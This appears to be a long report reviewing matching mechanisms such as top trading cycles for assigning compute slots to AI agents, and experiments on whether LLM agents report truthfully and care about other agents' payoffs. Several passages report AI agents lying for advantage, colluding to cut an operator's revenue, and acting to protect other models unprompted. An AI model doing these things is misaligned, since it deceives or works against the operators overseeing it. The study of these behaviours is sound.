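Agents might own a chance of getting a slot rather than the slot itself. In *Trading Probabilities Along Cycles* (Altuntaş and Phan, 2022), agents trade these chances in cycles. If one agent has a 20% chance of getting slot a, another has a 40% chance of getting slot b, and each wants the other's slot, they exchange 20 percentage points. When several agents own chances of getting the same slot, a fixed priority order determines whose chance is traded first.

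These rules are efficient in the sense that no other allocation of chances is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, however much the agents value each step in their rankings. But if even one agent starts with shares of more than one slot, no rule in this family can be strategy-proof and also guarantee every agent odds at least as good as its starting odds.

A three-agent example shows why. D and E each start with a 50% chance of getting slot x, E and L each have a 50% chance of getting slot y, and D and L each have a 50% chance of getting slot z. D's chance at x trades before E's, L's chance at y trades before E's, and D's chance at z trades before L's.

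| Agent | Initial shares | True ranking | Result if all are honest | Result if D puts y first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Half of x, half of z | x, y, z | Half of x, half of z | Half of x, half of y |
| E | Half of x, half of y | y, z, x | All of y | Half of y, half of z |
| L | Half of y, half of z | x, z, y | Half of x, half of z | Half of x, half of z |

If D is honest, it keeps its share of x. E then trades its own share of x for L's share of y, and nobody will give D anything for its share of z. If D pretends to like y best, it trades its share of x for L's share of y. E keeps its remaining share of y and next wants z, so D can trade its share of z for E's share of x. D still has a 50% chance of getting x, but otherwise it now gets its second choice instead of its third.

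An operator could avoid this by assigning ownership of whole slots by lottery and then running ordinary TTC. Such lotteries are strategy-proof, but Altuntaş and Phan note that they aren't generally efficient. Neither approach covers physical shares, such as half of a GPU's memory, which cluster schedulers allocate by other rules.

### When an agent drops out

A TTC loop works only if every member hands over its slot. *Robust Exchange* (Kamada and Yasuda, 2025) studies agents that drop out after the rule has chosen the trades but before the trades take place. If such an agent takes its original slot with it, the agent due to receive that slot would get nothing in return for its own, so it keeps its own. The same then happens to the next agent, and so on until none of the loop's trades take place.

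Long loops are therefore risky. In simulations with 200 agents and random rankings, about a fifth of the agents were in loops of 18 or more. If each agent has a 2% chance of dropping out, an 18-agent loop has about a 30% chance of failing. Kamada and Yasuda prove that, for any fixed dropout rate, the share of agents who complete a trade under TTC approaches zero as the market grows.

This risk also gives agents a reason to lie. In the earlier example with P, Q and R, a three-way trade gives each agent its favourite. Suppose P values q at 10, r at 9.5 and its own slot at 0, and each agent has a 10% chance of dropping out. The three-way trade succeeds with probability 0.729, so P averages 7.29 if it is honest. If P claims to like r best, it swaps directly with R, which succeeds with probability 0.81, and P averages about 7.70. In this example, P gains by lying whenever its second choice is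 worth more than 90% of its first.

Kamada and Yasuda's alternative, the *k-greedy* rule, allows at most *k* agents in a loop:

1. It carries out every loop of at most *k* agents in which all members get their favourite slots.
2. It then goes through the remaining agents in a fixed order. Each agent gets the best slot it can obtain through a loop of at most *k* remaining agents, as long as no member receives a slot it likes less than its own.
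3. If several loops would give the agent that slot, the rule chooses between them by the preferences of the slot's holder, and then by those of the next agent in the loop.

The result is individually rational, and no other allocation with loops this short is better for some agents and worse for none. But the rule isn't strategy-proof. With *k* = 2 and P first in the order, P and Q swap and R keeps its own slot, its last choice. R can do better by claiming to like q best. Q already likes r best, so the rule carries out their swap in the first step.

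Other rules that cap loop size have similar problems. Ekici and Yenmez (2026), in *Minimally rational reallocation of objects*, consider three modest requirements. An agent that likes its own slot best should keep it. Two agents that like each other's slots best should swap. If an agent's second choice belongs to someone who wants the agent's slot most, the agent should either get its first choice or make that swap. No strategy-proof rule can meet all three if the cap is smaller than the number of agents in the market. If only two-way swaps are possible, no rule can meet even the third requirement alone for P, Q and R.

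Short loops can still be worth the loss of strategy-proofness. In simulations with 1,000 agents and a 10% dropout rate, *k*-greedy rules with *k* between 2 and 5 outperformed TTC at every level of the agents' rankings. With 200 agents and a 5% dropout rate, the results were more mixed. TTC gave more agents very good or very bad slots, while the *k*-greedy rules gave more agents moderately good ones. These simulations assume that agents report honestly.

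Whether a computing cluster has this problem depends on who controls the slots. If a scheduler controls all the machines, it can carry out every trade in a loop at once. An agent that crashes afterwards leaves its new slot idle, but the others can keep theirs. The scheduler could also rerun the exchange for agents whose trades fell through. In Kamada and Yasuda's simulations, TTC did better than the *k*-greedy rules when nobody dropped out of the second exchange, but not when agents could drop out again. The danger is greatest when separate organizations own the machines and can withdraw them before a trade takes place.

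### Newcomers without a slot

New agents often arrive with nothing to exchange. The rule that Abdülkadiroğlu and Sönmez proposed for housing with existing tenants can include them, because each vacant slot points to the remaining agent with the highest priority. A newcomer with high priority can take a vacant slot or trade it for an occupied one.

Suppose D holds slot d, slot v is vacant, and E and L are newcomers. D and L both prefer v to d, while E prefers d to v. If the priority order is E, L, D, then v points to E, E points to d, d points to D, and D points to v. This cycle gives d to E and v to D, and L gets nothing. If L comes first instead, L takes v, D keeps d, and E gets nothing.

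In Kawase's model, a newcomer's endowment is the option of remaining unmatched, so individual rationality guarantees only that newcomers won't get a slot they like less than having none. Existing holders have much stronger protection. If they all prefer their own slots to having none, each must end up with a slot, so no more newcomers can get slots than there are vacancies. In a full cluster, newcomers then get nothing, however urgent their tasks are. An operator who wants to admit them has to keep some slots vacant or let endowments expire.

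### The tasks that fit best

TTC is best suited to exchanging reserved time windows. Suppose ten agents each have one four-hour window on the same machine next week, and their deadlines and data arrive at different times. Each agent needs only one window and can rank all ten, and the scheduler can reassign all the windows at once. Exclusive sessions with a tool, such as a circuit simulator with a single licence, work the same way.

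Top trading cycles can also suit jobs that need one fixed package of resources, if agents trade whole packages. The method is poorly suited to a training run that needs a flexible mix of GPUs and memory, or to a pool of identical processors where agents mainly care how many they get.

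## Experiments on whether AI agents report truthfully

TTC depends on honest rankings, even in the exchanges that suit it best. Roth's theorem shows that a selfish agent can't gain by lying, but an agent that fails to see this may lie anyway, and other agents can lose their slots as a result too. Economists have tested TTC on people since the early 2000s, and many participants misreport. AI agents have been fairly honest so far, though less so under TTC than under simpler rules.

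### How often people tell the truth

In *School choice*, Chen and Sönmez (2006) had groups of 36 students compete for 36 places at seven fictional schools. Each participant began with a claim to a place at a local school, much as an agent begins with a slot. Participants earned up to $16 depending on which school they got. They knew only their own payoffs and played once.

Under TTC, 50.0% of participants reported truthfully when most of them favoured the same two schools, and 43.1% did so when preferences were random. These figures count participants as truthful even if they misordered schools below their local school, where the order can't matter. Around 30% of participants moved their local school up their list, although TTC already guaranteed them a place there if they got nothing better. In all, 56.3% received the school they had listed first, but only 31.3% received their true favourite.

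The same experiment tested deferred acceptance, in which participants apply to schools in the order they list them. Each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. Truthful reporting is again the best strategy, but the outcome may not be Pareto efficient for the applicants. In the experiment, more people reported truthfully under this rule (72.2% and 55.6%), and its outcomes were more efficient than those of TTC.

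What people know about one another also matters. In *School Choice and Information* (Pais and Pintér, 2006), 30 students ranked three schools in groups of five. Under TTC, 96.7% were truthful when they knew nothing about the others. That fell to 63.3% once they learned who had a claim to which school, and stayed there when they also learned everyone's preferences. This information can't make lying profitable under TTC, but it seems to tempt people to lie anyway. The sample was small, and every participant used TTC last, after six decisions under other rules, so practice may have raised all three figures.

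Chen, Liang and Sönmez (2016), in *School choice under complete information*, reused the 2006 setting in which most people favoured the same schools, but made everyone's preferences public. This time TTC beat deferred acceptance on both truth-telling and efficiency, so the human experiments don't settle which rule makes people more honest.

### Why honesty isn't obvious

The economist Shengwu Li proposed an explanation for such mistakes in 2017. Li calls a rule *obviously strategy-proof* if, whenever an agent chooses, the worst possible outcome of honesty is at least as good as the best possible outcome of a lie. An agent can then see that lying won't help without working out what the others might do.

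A serial dictatorship passes this test if agents choose live, one after another. On its turn, an agent can take its favourite remaining slot for certain, and any other choice gives it something worse.

TTC fails the test, as the original three-agent market shows. A ranks the slots b, c, a. If A honestly points to B, B and C might swap and leave A with a. If A falsely points to C, C might point back, and A would get c. Since A prefers c to a, comparing the worst honest outcome with the best dishonest one doesn't rule out the lie. To rule it out, A has to notice that the two outcomes depend on different reports from C, and that honesty does at least as well as the lie against each of them.

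Asking the agents one at a time doesn't solve the problem. If three agents each prefer both of the other slots to their own, the first one the operator asks faces the same choice as A. Li used this kind of argument to show that no procedure can make honesty obvious under TTC with three or more agents.

This test is stricter than the one in Doi and colleagues' work, which checks whether a lie improves an agent's best or worst case. A's lie of reporting c, b, a improves neither. Its best case is still b, which it gets if C keeps slot c and B wants slot a, and its worst case is still a.

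### An experiment with AI agents

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had five AI agents act as job seekers competing for five jobs. Other versions of the same market used students and high schools, or parents and nursery schools. The agents ran on either GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning off or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers used five sets of preferences and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, wording, preferences and rule.

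Each agent's instructions described the rule step by step, without naming it or saying that honesty was best. They also gave everyone's preferences and told the agent to aim for a job as high on its own list as possible. The agents therefore had no displacement concerns.

This version of TTC uses priorities instead of endowments. Each job seeker points to its favourite company, and each company points to the remaining job seeker it ranks highest. A job seeker can therefore start with first claim to several jobs or to none. The table shows the fifth set of preferences. The last column shows what would happen if S5 played safe by listing C1, where it already has first claim.

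| Job seeker | True ranking | First claim to | Job if all are honest | Job if S5 lists C1 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | C2, C3, C1, C5, C4 | C5 | C5 (4th choice) | C5 (4th choice) |
| S2 | C1, C2, C3, C4, C5 | C3 | C1 (1st choice) | C2 (2nd choice) |
| S3 | C2, C3, C4, C5, C1 | None | C2 (1st choice) | C3 (2nd choice) |
| S4 | C2, C3, C1, C5, C4 | C4 | C4 (5th choice) | C4 (5th choice) |
| S5 | C3, C4, C1, C5, C2 | C1, C2 | C3 (1st choice) | C1 (3rd choice) |

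If everyone is honest, S5 and S2 trade their claims to C1 and C3, and both get their first choices. S3 then gets C2, because S5 no longer needs its claim to it. If S5 plays safe, all three do worse and no other agent does better. Many participants in Chen and Sönmez's experiment made the same kind of mistake when they ranked their local school higher than they truly preferred it.

### How honest the AI agents were

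Gemini's truth-telling rate under TTC was mostly between 70% and 90%. The table compares this with the other rules. The *efficiency-adjusted* rule runs deferred acceptance, removes applications that blocked other people without helping the applicant, and then runs deferred acceptance again. An applicant can sometimes gain by lying under this rule.

| Rule | Is honesty always best? | Truthful reports by people | Truthful reports by AI agents |
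|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | About 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | About 70% | 87% |
| TTC | Yes | 43–97% | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini |

The human range for TTC comes from Chen and Sönmez and from Pais and Pintér. The other human figures are the ones Hoshino and colleagues use for comparison. They also quote 56% to 72% for TTC from the 2006 school experiment, but those are the experiment's figures for deferred acceptance. The AI figures for deferred acceptance and its adjusted version are averages over the fourth and fifth sets of preferences.

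The AI agents faced a stricter standard than people did in the 2006 experiment, because a report counted as truthful only if all five places were correct. The agents were still clearly less reliable under TTC than under a serial dictatorship. GPT-5.2 was generally more truthful under TTC than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, but Gemini was generally less truthful, even though TTC is the only one of these two rules that makes honesty the best policy.

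Li's theory doesn't explain this pattern. Honesty was common under both the serial dictatorship and deferred acceptance, though neither was obviously strategy-proof. The serial dictatorship lacked this property because the agents submitted complete lists in advance. An honest agent that chose last could get its worst job, while a dishonest one that chose early could get its second choice.

The length of the reasoning may matter more. In the first set of preferences, all companies rank the job seekers in the same order, so they all point to the same job seeker, who takes its favourite job and leaves. TTC then works just like a serial dictatorship. GPT-5.2 was significantly less truthful under TTC than under deferred acceptance in every set but this one. That fits the idea that agents struggle to follow long chains of claims, but one set of preferences is weak evidence.

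Familiarity with the rule may also make agents more truthful. Some agents named the rule or mentioned a dominant strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions did neither. They had presumably learned about these rules from their training data. If so, agents could report less truthfully when an operator modifies TTC to handle dropouts or identical slots, because much less has been written about the modified rules.

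The comparison between deferred acceptance and its adjusted version is slightly uncertain because the paper's appendix prints the same instructions for both rules. The duplication is probably a printing error, since agents given identical instructions would be unlikely to behave so differently.

### Agents that lie when it pays

An agent that copied out its true list would appear perfectly honest even if it didn't understand the mechanism. Hoshino and colleagues could check for this because they also tested the Boston mechanism, where agents can often do better by lying. In it, each company permanently hires the highest-ranked applicant among those who list it first. Jobs that remain open then go to applicants who list them second, and so on.

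In the fifth set of preferences, S4 gets its last choice, C4, if it reports truthfully. But S5 is the only job seeker who lists C3 first, and C3 ranks S4 above S5, so S4 can get C3, its second choice, by listing it first.

The agents misreported far more under this rule than under any other. In S4's position, agents that lied were likely to get a job at least as good as the one they would have gotten by being honest. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, agents that lied often did worse than if they had been honest, even in markets where the right lie would have helped them. These models were willing to lie for an advantage, and they were better at finding the right lie when the rule was simple.

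This is only partly reassuring for TTC, because better reasoning would also help agents with strong displacement concerns to find profitable lies.

### What the lies cost

TTC usually produced Pareto-efficient outcomes in 80% to 100% of trials. But the share fell below 50% in some settings that used the job-market wording and the third, fourth and fifth sets of preferences.

A modest rate of lying can do this much damage because several agents have to be honest at once. If each of five agents is truthful 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five are truthful in only 59% of trials. At 80%, all five are truthful in only 33%. Most settings did better than these figures because many lies are harmless, such as when an agent reverses the order of two jobs it had no chance of getting.

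In the second and fourth sets, both rules would have produced efficient outcomes if every agent had reported truthfully, but TTC produced them less often than deferred acceptance did. TTC has the stronger theoretical guarantee, but the agents' behaviour under deferred acceptance more than offset this advantage.

The wording affected the results even though the rankings and rules stayed the same. Averaged over the whole experiment, truth-telling was about 4 percentage points lower with the job-market wording than with either school wording, and the share of efficient outcomes was about 7 points lower. GPT-5.2 was especially sensitive to the wording. Hoshino and colleagues didn't test why. An agent that is honest about school places may not be equally honest about GPUs, so it makes sense for operators to test agents with the instructions they will receive.

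### What happens without a central rule

Hoshino and colleagues also let the agents negotiate. In one version, the software paired job seekers and companies at random in each round, and each pair exchanged messages. In the other, job seekers chose whom to approach. Negotiations ended when everyone had a match or after 30 rounds.

With random pairing, no setting produced efficient outcomes in more than 46% of trials. Letting job seekers choose raised the share, but it mostly stayed below 70%. A serial dictatorship reached at least 99% in every setting, and TTC beat both kinds of negotiation in most settings.

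With the second set of preferences, however, GPT-5.2 agents that could choose whom to approach did as well as TTC or better, reaching efficient outcomes in 84% to 93% of trials, depending on the wording. A central rule is still safer, because an operator usually won't know in advance whether a market is easy.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested negotiation with two small Llama models. Two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields a total value of 400, while splitting both goods equally yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. In free conversation, the agreements averaged 75% and 76% of the maximum for the two models, so on average the agents gained almost nothing from their different tastes.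 Requiring offers in a fixed format raised the larger model's average to about 83%, but the smaller model's reached only 76% to 78%.

In a harder test, three agents had to agree on who should do each of five tasks. They succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials, and that agreement achieved about half of the possible efficiency. The cause isn't clear, because the six-round limit, the need to accept exactly the same assignment and the strict message format could each have contributed. The test is still relevant because a compute exchange also has to assign several indivisible items among three or more parties.

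### Truthful bids in an auction

The same study tested honesty in a second-price auction with three bidders, whose two highest values for the item were 90 and 65. As under TTC, a selfish agent does best by reporting truthfully.

With both models, the item went to the right bidder in all 30 trials. The larger model's winning bid was 90 every time. The smaller model's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100, and only one of the 30 was exactly truthful.

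These errors do not hurt the smaller model in this auction, because any bid above 65 wins at the same price, but they could in another. If the agent bid 75, it would lose to a rival who bid 80, even though it would have gained by winning at that price. If it bid 100, it could win at 95 and lose 5 points.

Efficient outcomes are therefore weak evidence that agents understand a rule. An operator who looked only at who received the item would have rated the two models equally. Errors in parsing the agents' answers can also mislead. Albayaydh and Zhao's program initially took the first number in each answer as the bid, which made the larger model look less truthful than it was.

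### When low bids help everyone

In TTC and second-price auctions, a selfish agent's best report doesn't depend on what the other agents report. It does under the *Kelly mechanism*, which divides a resource such as network capacity. Each agent reports how much money it will pay and receives a share of the resource in proportion to its payment.

Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at 2. If both bid 0.5, each gets half, worth 1, and is left with 0.5 after paying. Neither can gain by changing its bid alone. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but is left with 0.9, and the operator collects 0.2 instead of 1.

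Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, gave this problem to agents running on Gemini Pro. When two agents were told to maximize their profit in a single round, they settled on bids that neither could improve on by changing its own bid alone. Other agents were told that they would play ten rounds and that they would all benefit from lowering their bids together. They were also advised to signal cooperation with a low bid and punish anyone who exploited it. Two such agents came close to the best joint outcome.

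The agents' instructions explain much of this result. When Yao and colleagues told agents only to maximize their total profit over many rounds, the agents changed their behaviour slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. The experiment shows that agents can carry out a plan to cooperate at the operator's expense once somebody suggests it, but not that they would usually think of one themselves.

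A daily compute exchange would give agents similar opportunities to collude, because TTC's protection against group misreporting doesn't cover favours repaid in a later exchange.

Yao and colleagues describe their agents' behaviour with a formula that adds a weighted sum of the other agents' payoffs to each agent's own. The weight falls as the last round approaches, and it drops almost to zero when another agent bids too high. They built the formula from the agents' written reasoning and fitted it to the agents' choices, so it summarises behaviour but doesn't measure motives. But if compute agents behave the same way, their displacement concerns could pass the gap test at one time and fail it at another.

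### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests TTC on agents that both own their slots and care what others receive. Chen and Sönmez's participants had something close to endowments, but the payments gave them no reason to care what others received. Hoshino and colleagues' agents had neither endowments nor displacement concerns, and newer models have since replaced both models used in the study.

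The researchers could fill this gap with the A-B-C market from the impossibility examples, running A on an AI model and having simple programs report honestly for B and C. In this market, A values slot b at 3, slot c at 2 and its own slot, a, at 0, and it loses *p* points if B gets slot a. A passes the gap test when *p* is below 1.

Experimenters could then vary *p* and what A knows. In one condition, A knows the others' lists, and B and C both rank *a* first. In the other, A doesn't know their lists, and every ranking is equally likely.

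| Loss to A if B gets slot a (*p*) | A's payoff from honesty, lists known | A's payoff from putting c first, lists known | A's best report, lists unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | Honest |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | Honest |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Honest |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | c, a, b |

The first row measures ordinary mistakes, since A has no reason to lie there. We need this baseline to tell whether an agent that lied at *p* = 2 had found a profitable lie or had misunderstood the rule. The second row tests whether agents stay honest when their displacement concern is too weak to justify lying.

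The third row would be the most informative. Lying raises A's payoff from 1 to 2 when the lists are known, but A should still tell the truth when they are unknown, even though it fails the gap test. An agent that lied equally often in both cases would be reacting to its dislike of B without working out what the lie achieves.

If A is truthful about 80% of the time when *p* is 0, the researchers would need around 300 reports in each setting to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 70%. They should also try different descriptions of the rule. A description in which the agent owns a slot, can always keep it and may trade it for a better one could be easier to follow than Hoshino and colleagues' account of companies, priorities and closed loops. A second stage could replace the programs with AI agents, so A would also have to judge whether B and C were likely to tell the truth.

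## Experiments on whether AI agents care what others receive

Researchers have mostly measured how much AI agents care about what others receive by having the agents keep, give away or swap points or other items rather than compute slots. The results can still show whether an agent would accept a worse share to benefit another.

An agent may care what another agent receives because of its assigned goal, as when both work for the same user. An operator can often anticipate this by finding out which agents work together. Such concerns can also appear without an assigned goal. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models have acted to protect other models although nobody told them to. An operator can learn about these dispositions only by testing for them.

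A good test needs both choices that leave the agent's own points unchanged and choices that reduce them. Suppose an agent gets 5 points whatever it does, and decides whether a peer gets 3 or 8. Any concern for the peer, however weak, can settle this choice, so it can't show how strong the concern is. Now suppose the peer gets 8 only if the agent accepts 4 points instead of 5. An agent that cares enough about the peer may agree, but one that uses its concern only to break ties will refuse, so this choice alone can miss a weak concern.

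### The Fehr-Schmidt model

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple way to measure how much people dislike inequality. If an agent receives *x* and one other agent receives *y*, the first agent's utility is:

*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The agent loses α, the *envy weight*, for each point it is behind and β, the *guilt weight*, for each point it is ahead. Both weights are zero for a selfish agent.

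When the agent is ahead, the formula simplifies to (1 − β)*x* + β*y*, so the guilt weight β is also the weight on the other agent's payoff. If the agent gives away one point, it loses 1 − β in utility from its own payoff and gains β from the other agent's. If β is above one half, the agent gains by giving points away until the two are equal. With a weight of 0.6, for instance, keeping all 10 points is worth 10 − 6 = 4, while an equal split is worth 5. With a weight of 0.25, keeping all 10 is worth 7.5 and an equal split is still worth 5, so the agent keeps everything.

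The same reasoning applies to slots. Suppose an agent could take a slot worth 10 to it and leave another agent with 1, or take a slot worth 6 and leave the other with 5. With a guilt weight of 0.6, the agent values the first option at 4.6 and the second at 5.4. It chooses the slot worth 6, so its preferences are not own-share-first.

A guilt weight below one half doesn't guarantee own-share-first preferences, because a small sacrifice may bring the other agent a large gain. Suppose an agent can take 10 and leave the other agent 1, or take 9 and leave it 6. With a guilt weight of only 0.25, the agent prefers the second option, by 8.25 to 7.75. As in the gap test, the result depends on how much the agent loses by moving to the next-best slot.

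Envy can also outweigh an agent's concern for its own share. An agent that is behind will give up a point if doing so makes the other agent lose more than 1 + 1/α points, where α is the envy weight, and still leaves the other ahead. With an envy weight of 0.5, the other agent would have to lose more than 3 points.

The Fehr-Schmidt model averages the gaps between an agent and everyone else, which makes giving a point to another agent less attractive in larger groups. Suppose an agent in a ten-agent market is ahead of the other nine and gives a point to one of them. Its lead over that agent shrinks by 2 and its lead over each of the other eight by 1, a total of 10. The average lead falls by 10/9, so giving the point is worthwhile only if β exceeds 0.9. With three agents, the threshold is 2/3.

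### Estimates for Gemma and GPT-4o

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) used the ultimatum game to estimate both weights for Gemma-7B, a small Google model. In this game, a proposer offers to split a sum with a responder, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. The sums ranged from 2 to 10, and the model played each version 100 times.

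Gemma's estimated guilt weight was about 0.54, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for people, and its estimated envy weight was about 0.45, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 for people. Taken at face value, the guilt weight means that Gemma would give up its own points to equalise payoffs with one other agent. But the weight is only just above the one half needed for that, and it is below the two thirds needed in a three-agent market.

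There are also reasons to doubt the estimate. A selfish proposer might offer nearly half because it fears rejection. If the proposer is sure that the responder will accept, the formula predicts an equal split for every guilt weight above one half, so we can't tell from generous offers whether the weight is 0.54 or 0.9. The estimated envy weight also implies that Gemma would reject an offer of 1 or 2 out of 10, but Gemma accepted almost any positive offer.

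The ultimatum game could in principle show whether proposers care enough about what the other player receives to give up some of their own points. But proposers may also offer more because they fear rejection, which makes the result hard to interpret. The game also can't show whether proposers care about the other player's share only when their own is unaffected, because every change in the offer changes the proposer's own share.

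*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) includes a sequential prisoner's dilemma. The second player knows the first player's choice and ends the game with its own, so fear of rejection plays no part. In one version, after the first player cooperates, the second can take 90 points and leave the first with 10, or cooperate so that both get 45. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time, compared with 15% for people. Cooperating gives up 45 points and gives the other player 35 more. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a player does this only if its guilt weight is above 0.56.

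GPT-4o's estimated guilt weight across this game, the ultimatum game and a trust game was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people. Its envy weight was only 0.04. The fitted formula also includes a small weight on acting as one would want everyone to act.

Compared with the Gemma estimate, this is stronger evidence that a model may put another's payoff above its own. However, GPT-4o cooperated at much the same rate whether cooperating meant giving up a little or a lot of its own payoff. The paper suggests GPT-4o may have followed a fixed rule of cooperating when possible, and warns against treating the weights as its true preferences. Two of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the same games, except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game. An operator therefore can't assume that one model's guilt weight applies to another, even if both come from the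 same company.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

An agent that contributes little to a shared project may not care about its partner, or it may have failed to think ahead. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates both possibilities together. One part of the model describes how much an agent values its own payoff, its partner's payoff, equality and the environment. The other part describes how the agent makes decisions, including how far it plans ahead, how consistently it picks the best option and how often it repeats its last action. The method calculates how likely the agent's actual choices would have been under each combination of values and decision habits, and gives more weight to the combinations that make those choices more likely.

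Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, each with about 30 billion parameters, played three games in which helping a partner or protecting a shared resource could conflict with earning more themselves. Each game had 500 scenarios. The partner was a program whose rule was available to the model, so the model didn't have to guess how the partner would behave. The models also made one-shot choices of the kind economists use to measure people's preferences.

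Without instructions about what to value, the models weighted their own and their partner's payoffs about equally in the one-shot choices, but gave their partner's payoff almost no weight in the games. Poor planning can't fully explain this difference, because even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their one-shot choices predicted. An operator who tested agents only with simple questions about sharing might therefore overestimate how much they care about others in an actual exchange.

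Instructions had a much larger effect. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 descriptions of what an agent should value. In the games, the average weight on the partner's payoff was 0.05 for agents told to disregard it and 0.93 for agents told to value only the partner's material payoff. The table shows how much the partner would have to gain for an agent to give up one point. It assumes the agent stays ahead in the Fehr-Schmidt cases, and it leaves out any separate concern for equality in the others.

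| Agents | Weight on the other's payoff | Gain the other needs for each point given up |
|---|---|---|
| People, in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* | 0.24 | More than 3.2 |
| Gemma-7B, in Corazzini and colleagues | 0.54 | More than 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | More than 0.6 |
| Newer models without instructions, one-shot choices | About 0.5 | More than about 1 |
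| Newer models without instructions, games | Near 0 | Very large |
| Newer models told to disregard the partner's payoff, games | 0.05 | More than 18 |
| Newer models told to value only the partner's payoff, games | 0.93 | More than 0.08 |

Instructions to care about others can thus easily outweigh an agent's concern for its own share. If a user tells an agent to put a teammate first, the operator should expect the agent to accept a much worse slot to help that teammate.

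Without instructions, the newer models showed almost no concern for equality in either setting, unlike Gemma-7B and GPT-4o. The formulas may explain part of the difference, because the Fehr-Schmidt model treats generosity towards a poorer partner as guilt, while Abels and colleagues estimate concern for the partner separately from concern for equality. But both concerns were close to zero in the games, so differences between the models or the games probably matter too.

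These games can identify a concern strong enough to outweigh the agent's own payoff. They are less informative about weak concerns, because a weight near zero could mean the agent is indifferent to its partner or would help only when doing so doesn't reduce its own payoff. Abels and colleagues also used one wording for each description, so a user's own instructions might have a different effect.

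Even instructions that don't mention other agents can change how much an agent cares about them. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) gave pairs of Llama-3.3-70B agents personas that differed in their attitude to risk. The average weight an agent put on its partner's outcome was 0.31 when both were risk-seeking, but zero when a risk-seeking agent was paired with a neutral one. The average over all pairs was 0.21, compared with 0.34 for people. Agents' weights varied widely, and some were negative.

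### Giving up points to hold back a rival

Agents may also accept less to leave another agent with less. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, gave eight models menus that assigned points to the model and a peer. In one choice, the model could get 5 points while the peer got 7, or get 4 while the peer got 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always took the second option.

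In the Fehr-Schmidt model, an agent would make this choice only if its envy weight exceeded its guilt weight by more than one half. But the estimated guilt weights for Gemma-7B and GPT-4o are higher than their envy weights. Mistral Small, which Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe as consistently cooperative, also reliably chose the second option and called it fair. Grok-3-mini instead prioritized its own points, and a Qwen model gave up four points to lower a peer's score after the peer made an aggressive move.

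The menu can reveal a concern that outweighs the agent's own share, because the agent has to give up points to hold the peer back. No two options give the agent the same number of points, so a concern that only breaks ties would not show up.

The prompts may also have encouraged this hostility. The instructions described a scored evaluation, and later messages told each model whether it was ahead of or behind its peer, so a model could reasonably have concluded that its task was to win. Agents competing for customers or leaderboard places might likewise treat the allocation of compute slots as a contest, even if no user told them to obstruct a rival.

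### Favouring one's own group

Psychologists have long known that people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents do the same, using 64 agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to allocate points between two others. In one version, the middle option gave both recipients 12 points, and each step towards the first option moved one point from the second recipient to the first.

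When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents chose options close to the middle. When only one belonged to the agent's own group, the average choice was close to an option that gave 15 points to the member and 9 to the outsider. The favouritism disappeared when Wang and colleagues told the agents that everyone in the other group was human.

The allocators never gave points to themselves, so even a concern for what others receive that only broke ties could have produced the whole effect. The experiment can detect such a concern, but it doesn't test whether the agents would have given up anything of their own to act on it.

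In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and could keep none for itself. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions. In some of these it could keep points, so giving them away left it with fewer. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models this way and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

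When agents could not keep points for themselves, group names alone had a large effect on most models, even without a record of earlier rounds. The names led GPT-5.6 Terra to give its own group 9.6 points more than the other group, but only 2.3 more when it could keep points. Among the twelve models that reacted strongly to the names when they could not keep points, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when they could. Tests like Wang and colleagues', in which agents give up nothing by giving, can therefore exaggerate how much group names will matter when giving leaves agents with less.

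The record of earlier rounds mattered more in costly decisions. For eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models, it added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism. To find out why, Chen replaced the real records with invented ones. The table shows how many more points agents gave to a member of their own group than to an outsider. Negative numbers mean they favoured the outsider.

| Model | Record shows each group favouring itself | Record shows everyone splitting equally | Record shows own group favouring the other |
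|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

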